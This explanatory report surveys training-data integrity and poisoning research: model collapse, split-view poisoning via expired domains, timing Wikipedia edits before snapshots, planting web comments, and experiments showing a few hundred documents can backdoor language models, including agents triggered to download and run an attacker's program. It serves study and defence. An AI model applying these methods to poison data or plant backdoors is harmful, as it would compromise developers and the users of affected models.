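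The requirement "the system must have integrity", in the sense that covers all four kinds, is too vague to test. An engineer first has to break it into specific requirements, such as one for the hospital's thermometer and another for who may see an allergy record.

### When models learn from other models' text

Text written by AI models is a harder case because the data may get worse without any tampering or obvious mistake. Suppose a language model writes articles for a health website. The owner approves them, nobody alters them afterward, and every sentence may be true. A developer then trains a new model on these articles, and the website uses the new model to write the next batch.

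Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied this kind of loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which *Nature* published in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on text the first one generated, and repeated this for several generations. The later models got worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers called the effect "model collapse".

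A simplified calculation shows how rare material disappears. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents mentions an unusual drug reaction, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, the probability that none of them mentions the reaction is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on those documents cannot learn about the reaction, and neither can any later model in the chain. If the reaction is still mentioned after the first round, it can disappear in the second or third.

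The most severe version of the experiment discarded all the human-written text after the first generation. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, tested what happens when developers keep all the earlier data and add generated data to it, using small language models and models for images and molecules. Performance declined when new data replaced the old, but adding to the old data avoided the collapse.

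They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line or plane to data. If *c* is the error of the first model, the expected error after *n* generations is:

- with replacement: *c* × *n*
- with accumulation: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds about 1.64*c*

When new data replaces the old, each generation adds its full error to the previous generation's. If the data accumulates instead, the newest data is only 1/*n* of the total by generation *n*, and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/*n*².

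Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they can keep their old crawls when they collect new pages. The 2024 result is therefore a warning about discarding human-written text, but it doesn't show that every model trained partly on generated text will collapse. However, the models tested were small, and a developer who crawls the web today can't be sure how much of the new text came from a model.

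The drug reaction in the calculation disappears from the dataset without anyone writing a false sentence. A fact-checker could approve every document and still miss the loss, because completeness is a property of the whole collection. Only the broad sense of integrity covers this loss. But a developer who wants to preserve human-written text mainly needs to know the origin of each document, specifically whether a person wrote it.

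### Three separate questions

However people define integrity, whether data is unaltered, who made it, and whether it is true are separate questions. CrowdStrike's file was apparently unaltered and certainly came from CrowdStrike, but it still crashed the computers that loaded it. If an intruder breaks into the hospital's records and corrects a drug name that a doctor mistyped, the record is now true, even though it has been altered and its author is unknown.

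The answers also require different evidence. Hashes help show that a page is unaltered, and signatures help show who signed it, although the signer may have copied the text or had a model write it. Someone has to consult the medical evidence to find out whether amoxicillin is dangerous for a patient with a penicillin allergy. A computer can check the hashes and signatures of a billion pages, but those checks don't show whether the medical advice on any of them is correct.

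## How can an outsider get altered content into training data?

Outsiders can get altered text or images into training data without breaking into anyone's computer. Researchers have described three ways: buying a web address that a dataset still lists, editing Wikipedia shortly before its operators copy it, and posting comments on other people's websites. A developer who uses such data trusts, without any guarantee, that an old address still leads to the same picture, that a copy of Wikipedia contains only text its editors would keep, or that the words on a page come from the page's owner.

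The page itself may have no unauthorized changes, so the integrity failure is in the dataset, which no longer contains what the developer meant to collect.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could get altered content into training data through expired web addresses or Wikipedia. Most of the team worked at Google or ETH Zurich. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter some training data, and studied the damage that would follow.

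### Addresses that change hands

Some image datasets list web addresses instead of containing the pictures. Each entry pairs a picture's address with its caption or label, and users download the pictures themselves. Publishers leave the pictures out because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, from the nonprofit LAION, lists five billion pairs, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes.

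Suppose the hospital's website showed a photograph of an amoxicillin capsule, and a dataset lists the photograph's address with the caption "amoxicillin capsule". The hospital later lets its domain name lapse. A stranger registers the name and puts a photograph of a different drug at the old address. Every developer who then downloads the dataset gets the wrong photograph with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues named this "split-view poisoning", because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content at the same address.

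The list hasn't changed, so a hash of it would still match. The hashes LAION published with LAION-5B covered the addresses and captions but not the pictures. The stranger can't rewrite a caption or add an address, but she doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because her picture stays up for as long as she pays for the domain name.

To find out how common this opportunity was, the team looked up every domain name in ten datasets four times, from two data centers in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names that speculators held, because those cost more and take longer to buy. The table shows five of the datasets, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

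| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. Older lists of image addresses tend to have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

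Owning an expired domain matters only if people still download from it. The team therefore bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error so that nobody's data changed. To separate dataset downloads from other traffic, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains, including some from all six, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. More than 800 downloads met this strict test, and a hostile owner could have poisoned them.

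### Changing one picture's label

The team then tested whether wrong pictures under unchanged captions would affect a model. They used OpenCLIP, a program that trains a model to match images with text. To classify a picture, such a model turns the picture and each possible label into lists of numbers, then chooses the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's.

To target a label such as "apple", the researchers found 1,000 entries in LAION-400M whose captions contained that word and whose domains were for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with the same unrelated picture, so the model was repeatedly trained on that picture with captions about apples. They did this for ten labels, and the trained model gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. They also tried to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag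 ten other pictures, all harmless, as unsafe, and succeeded with 90% of them.

The 1,000 images replaced for each target are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, but to save money the team trained one model with all twenty targets, so the dataset held about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005%. Ten pictures per attack is a small sample. Still, the result shows that an attacker can succeed without the control over captions that earlier experiments had assumed. The attack changes how the model treats one chosen picture, so its success is little evidence of whether the model would still recognize an ordinary apple.

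The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. They looked for domains that had changed both owner and images since a dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, one domain with more than ten images met both criteria, and its new owner, a speculator, answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, so the researchers could inspect only a sample of a few thousand. Nothing in the sample looked malicious, but they could have missed a small attack.

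### How dataset maintainers responded

Reviewers at the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset from the past decade lacked it. The reviewers were right that the paper broke no existing defense, but a defense works only if people use it, and publishing hashes had not been enough to ensure that. Two small older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes of their images. The team examined six popular download scripts for each dataset, and only one of the six could check the hashes.

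After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. However, three datasets released after the paper first appeared, RefinedWeb, OBELISC and MMC4-FF, did not include hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made checking the hashes optional because the check also rejects images that their owners have only resized, and many users would rather have more data.

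### A Wikipedia edit that outlasts its correction

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from existing copies, which buying an old domain doesn't change. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, forbids crawlers to copy the live site. It instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use for training.

Suppose someone deletes the word "not" from a sentence about amoxicillin in a Wikipedia article, and an editor restores it ten minutes later. If the snapshot program copies the article during those ten minutes, the false sentence stays in that snapshot and in every dataset built from it. Carlini and colleagues called this "frontrunning poisoning" because the bad edit gets into the snapshot ahead of the correction.

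A randomly timed edit would seldom fall in the right ten minutes. At the time of the study, however, Wikimedia announced when each snapshot began and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article.

The researchers also needed to know how long bad edits last, so they searched 18 months of public edit history for edits whose comments described them as reversals. On English Wikipedia, about half of the reversals came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour. The team made no edits of its own because it considered that unethical, so these times come from other people's vandalism and mistakes.

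A bad edit gets into the snapshot if it is in place before the program copies the article and if no editor reverses it before then. For an edit made *a* minutes after the predicted copying time (*a* can be negative), the team's estimate of the share of articles affected amounts to

*A*(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ(*a*)) × *b*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *D* is the set of articles, *p*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that an editor reverses the edit to article *i* before the program copies it, and *b*ᵢ(*a*) is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 if it comes too late. An early edit gives editors longer to notice it, but a late one may miss the snapshot. With the best compromise between these risks, an attacker could get altered versions of an estimated 6.5% of English articles into the snapshot. Where the copying time was uncertain, the estimate used whichever time was worse for the attacker.

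The researchers expected real rates to be lower, because anyone who edited thousands of articles in a day would run into limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses. The team had also chosen the best value of *a* with hindsight. But the estimate counts only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could repeat an edit after an editor removed it. The 6.5% is therefore closer to the chance that one well-timed edit survives than to the share of Wikipedia that anyone could corrupt in one night.

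For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were more exposed than the English one. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Google trained an early multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia text.

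### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness when Carlini and colleagues reported it. Carlini's team had suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot until editors had time to reverse bad edits.

Wikimedia has since rebuilt part of its export system, apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* says the purpose is to guarantee levels of service. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish the new files and cut the snapshots from two a month to one (Wikimedia, 2026). An attacker now has half as many chances a year, but a bad edit doesn't have to stay up any longer than before.

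Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes the internal table that the new files draw on, which holds the current version of every page. The half-hour predictions from 2022 may not apply to a table that updates daily, but a bad edit that is current when the table updates could presumably still reach the export. Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records the addition of SHA-256 hashes, but these can't reveal a bad edit that was already in the file.

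Wikimedia also kept the file of current articles, a common source for language models, on the old system. In its public notes on these changes, Wikimedia didn't mention random order, a review period or poisoning. Developers probably shouldn't assume the weakness is gone.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is now a small part of most large training datasets. It supplied over 75% of the words in the original BERT's training data, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models. If an attacker got a bad edit into 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents, about four in every 100,000 documents in Dolma 3 would be affected.

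Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the rest of the web. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on a great many websites. This attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit or which ones a developer will keep. The team's method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that a comment on a given page ends up in the training data:

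P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Each probability applies to what is left after the step before it.

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. WordPress, a program for running websites, was by far the most common platform.

To estimate how often a planted comment would survive text extraction, the researchers replaced real comments in stored web pages with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live websites. They then ran the text-extraction software that Dolma 3's developers had used, and the planted comment survived 71.9% of the time.

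The third factor combines three filters from Dolma 3. Rules about matters such as length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of what was left after that:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The product of the three factors is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

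These filters evaluate whole pages, so a bad comment is more likely to pass if it sits under a well-written article. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with planted comments passed at a rate of 5.5%, close to the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The team also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly increase how often they passed.

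### How many pages an attacker would need

Another team has reported that 250 documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To get 250 comments into the finished dataset at a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most attempts to post a comment would fail immediately, because 96.6% of pages have no comments. The attacker would post on only about 6,300 pages. Graf and colleagues thought automated commenting could reach between 100,000 and a million pages.

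The estimate leaves out several obstacles. The team counted a page as open if it showed comments, but many sites require an account to post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without one. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages passed the later steps at the same rate, the 190,000 would grow to more than 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments before a crawler arrived, and the researchers acknowledged that a stored page doesn't show these defenses. They tested the posting step on a WordPress site that ran on their own computers and allowed anonymous comments.

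The 0.13% also depends on one set of filters. Commercial developers use their own crawlers and rules, which they mostly don't publish, so their figure could be higher or lower.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished dataset. Reaching 0.13% would also require posting a comment on every crawled page that accepts them, which would take far more than 190,000 attempts.

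### Why advertisements failed

Anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on other people's pages, but the team found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots it examined in Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, and the network chooses an advertisement only when a browser loads the page, so nearly 93% of the slots were empty boxes. The team could not classify most of the rest.

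Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 pages again with software that acts like a full browser. This time most slots filled, but about 76% held a frame from another website. Browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page around them, so the advertiser's words didn't appear in the page's text. About 6% of the slots did contain text in the page itself, in which the researchers found topic links generated by Google and stray pieces of code, but nothing written by an advertiser.

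Web developers introduced these frames to keep advertisements from interfering with the page, and the frames protect training data only by accident. They don't protect against sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as ordinary text. The team left sponsored articles out of its study.

### What survives when a model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted content would survive the rewriting. They put four kinds of content into pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

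| Planted content | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company's product is better than a rival's | 65.3% |
| A harmful request with a compliant answer | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the question | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed strange strings and kept ordinary sentences, as one would expect from a program designed to preserve meaning. It would therefore defend fairly well against backdoors that need an exact trigger, but poorly against false claims in normal English.

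The 190,000 figure is harder to interpret because the 250-document result is about backdoors, which depend on a trigger, and a developer that rewrites its data would remove the trigger from most comments that contain one.

### What planted comments did to trained models

The researchers planted product claims in their own training runs. They wrote comparisons that favored Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, with reasons such as safety or cost. For each pair of companies, they put 40 comparisons into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then gave the model a question and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to an answer that preferred the company favored in training or to the same answer with the names swapped.

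The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then put each model through instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, using conversations that contained no planted text. Models trained on clean data favored the planted company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate when the researchers wrote it as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

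| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the planted text clearly changed the preferences of models of every size. Tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference of two or three points may be mostly noise.

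A transcript with user and assistant labels would also look odd under a blog post, and a developer could easily filter it out. The team therefore tried comments labeled only "Q" and "A", and comments with no labels. Before tuning, both worked about as well as the transcripts. After tuning, the unlabeled comments, which would be the hardest to spot, had no measurable effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model (a change of −0.3 points).

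These results are somewhat reassuring about product claims in assistants, but they come from models much smaller than commercial ones and from one instruction-tuning recipe. They don't show whether the effect keeps shrinking in larger models.

The experiments also used far more planted text than 250 comments. The largest model trained on 52 billion tokens, or about 40 per parameter, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. An attacker with a success rate of 0.13% would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments into the dataset. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller number would shift a model's preferences.

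## How much altered data does it take to change a model?

In October 2025, a team reported that 250 documents could give a model a simple backdoor, regardless of how much other data it trained on. Researchers had mainly described poisoned data as a share of the whole dataset. By that measure large models seemed fairly safe, because an attacker who needed to control 0.1% of a huge dataset would have to supply a huge amount of text. The team's result applies only to the backdoor it tested. Making a model believe something false, or run a command, seems to take more documents, and later training can weaken or remove what the documents taught.

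### Why a share looked like the right measure

The 0.1% figure comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, who trained all their models on 100 billion tokens and let the attacker write 100 million of them. Developers usually give larger models more data, though. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so for a model with *N* parameters, 0.1% of the data is

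0.001 × 20*N* = 0.02*N* tokens

That comes to 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, the attacker needs about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned samples as the dataset grows. The team came mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

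### The 250-document experiment

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, and ran each test three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

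Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short, unusual string) and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wants the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Zhang's team, who devised this attack, suggested that publishers might put the trigger on their pages so that assistants couldn't use the text.

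Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

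With either 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The team tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor lies in that range.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest dataset that the attacker controlled was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

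For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents were 0.0035% of the data. The attack worked equally well even though the share fell by a factor of about 22. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. But the 600-million and 2-billion models also learned the backdoor when the team trained them on twice the usual amount of clean data instead of half, so dilution itself seems to matter little for this backdoor.

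The estimate of 190,000 web pages treats a comment of roughly 50 tokens as equal to one of these documents, which are more than 30 times as long. Souly and colleagues tested no documents as short as a comment, so 250 comments might not be enough.

### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude goal, so the team also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies that its makers had saved during training and published. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on and hardly at all on their share.

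Models learn in batches, adjusting their parameters after each one, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. The team suspects that a model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behavior. When they filled whole batches with poisoned examples, the attack needed four batches, or about 4,100 examples, to work well. Fewer would probably be enough if they were spread across more batches. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number needed stays about the same as the dataset grows, but 250 won't necessarily be enough for every attack.

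The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and mixed in between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, the attack works half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and with about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same points, so it shouldn't be trusted far outside that range.

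The researchers got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who poisons web pages doesn't know the developer's learning rate, so they can't work out in advance exactly how many poisoned examples they need.

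### What later training removes

Continued training on clean data can make a backdoor fade. When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they didn't draw a general rule from only three cases. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

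Post-training is the harder test for a backdoor, and people mostly use models that have been through it. Souly and colleagues wrote that they had "not assessed how likely are backdoors to persist through realistic (safety) post-training". They did run a small simulation, training models that already had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Up to 2,000 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to almost nothing in Pythia, and 100 cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favored the defender because the examples directly targeted the bad behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that way.

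*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites both Zhang's team and Souly's team as showing that behaviors survived two standard stages of post-training. Zhang's team did show this, but Souly's team states in its appendix that its pretraining attacks did not persist.

Zhang's team trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then applied fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the answers that people preferred. The table shows what happened to four attacks, each with 0.1% of the pretraining data altered.

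| Attack | What the poisoned model does | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish after a trigger | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be private, after a trigger | Persisted |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers one product or states a false fact, without any trigger | Persisted |
| Jailbreak | Obeys harmful requests after a trigger | Did not persist |

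The trigger still had some effect on the jailbreak models, but in the published example the model answered a harmful request with incoherent text. A plausible explanation is that safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, while ordinary post-training doesn't teach it how to respond to a meaningless string. The German simulation also fits this explanation, because training against a behavior removed it.

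The gibberish attack also survived when Zhang's team cut the poison to 0.001%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. The two results are therefore closer than they look when one is given as "0.1%" and the other as "250 documents". Together they make it fairly likely that a few hundred documents can plant a gibberish backdoor that survives ordinary post-training, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Neither team has shown this directly.

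### Backdoors that run commands

A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance, but users can see that something is wrong. Hu and colleagues, working mostly through a fellowship program at Anthropic, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This training included the two stages that Zhang's team used, plus reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that software could score.

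The poisoned data trained the models to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that program at any time, so the same backdoor can do different things later.

The researchers wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant gives the command. Others, such as technical notes and descriptions of software changes, stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The plain statements worked far better. With one kind of trigger, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training replaces a learned pattern of conversation but leaves a learned "fact" in place. Statements are also harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

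One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The next table gives the results after all post-training for the plain statements, when they made up 0.1% of the data. The team ran each prompt 32 times, and an attack counts as a success in the "any of 32" columns if the agent gave the command at least once.

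| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's summary gives the 92.7% as "roughly 92%". The team uses that measure because an attacker who can reach many users may need only one success, but a single user who types one such request to the largest model faces a risk closer to 51%. The runs behind the averages also varied widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

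The two triggers are also harder to compare than they appear in the table. For the rare string, the researchers excluded any request to download or install something. For the file path, they used requests to set up software, and in their published example the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Such a request already brings the agent close to doing what the attacker wants, which may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

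The backdoor is clearly real. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the attacker's command, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The team counted commands that appeared in the agent's output, and another model judged that 98.5% of those it checked for the file path would have worked.

At 0.1%, the attacker has to plant about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with smaller amounts in the largest model, with one run per amount. Success after 32 tries fell from 20.0% at 0.1% of the data to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The slight rise at the smallest amount is probably due to chance. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in every model Souly's team trained. A command that has to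 survive post-training is evidently much harder to plant than gibberish. But these runs all used the same amount of data, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and we can't tell from them which mattered.

### False statements compete with true ones

An attacker who wants a model to give bad medical advice may not use a trigger. Daniel Alber and colleagues tested such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write false medical articles and mixed these into the training data of models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. Clinicians who didn't know which models were poisoned then judged whether the models' text was harmful.

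In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines. They used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. They reported a 4.8% increase in harmful content, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital comparing models by those scores would not have noticed the problem. The effect is small compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, but it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

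Alber's team estimated that the same attack on Meta's Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They scaled up from 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens by keeping the articles' share of the training data fixed. If the attack depends on the number of articles instead of their share, 2,000 would still be enough.

There is a reason to expect false claims to behave differently from triggers. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicts what the poison teaches. A false claim about amoxicillin has to compete with every accurate page on the subject. If an attacker plants *k* false documents in a dataset of *n* clean ones, and a fraction *r* of the clean ones covers the same question correctly, the false share of the relevant documents is

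*k* / (*k* + *rn*)

If no clean document contains a trigger, the attacker's documents are the only ones that do, however large the dataset is. When clean documents cover the same topic, the attacker's share shrinks as the dataset grows. For example, if one clean document in 100,000 explains that patients with a penicillin allergy should avoid amoxicillin, and an attacker plants 250 that deny it, a dataset of 10 million documents has 100 correct ones, and 71% of the relevant documents are false. The false share falls to 2.4% in a dataset of a billion, which has 10,000 correct ones.

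These percentages don't predict what a model would answer, because models don't simply count documents. But they do suggest that the share of false documents matters for well-covered subjects, while the number matters for obscure ones, such as a new drug or a small company. No experiment described here tested this by adding the same number of false documents to larger and larger datasets. Zhang's team planted false beliefs at a fixed 0.1%, and Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more planted text as well as more data.

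### Damage to ordinary writing

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this general damage instead of the success of a backdoor. They trained poisoned and clean models of the same size, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, and compared their perplexity on clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, the damage is

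Δ(*ε*) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

and it roughly followed Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

The exponent *a* determines how fast the damage shrinks as the poison becomes more diluted. Halder and colleagues proved that in a smooth enough setting it should normally be 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero, so a small change in its parameters raises the loss only by about the square of the change. If the poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*, the damage is proportional to *ε*², so a hundredth of the poison would do a ten-thousandth of the damage.

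The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, however. To explain this, they built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that ignores extreme values loses some of that information, but one that accepts them gives the poison more influence. If *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the best compromise between these two problems gives

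- *a* = *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data
- *a* = 2 − 2/*q* when there is far more data than parameters

With *q* = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. These formulas are exact only for the simplified model. The paper acknowledges that applying them to language models requires assumptions nobody has yet confirmed, and its experiments used larger shares of poison than most studies of backdoors.

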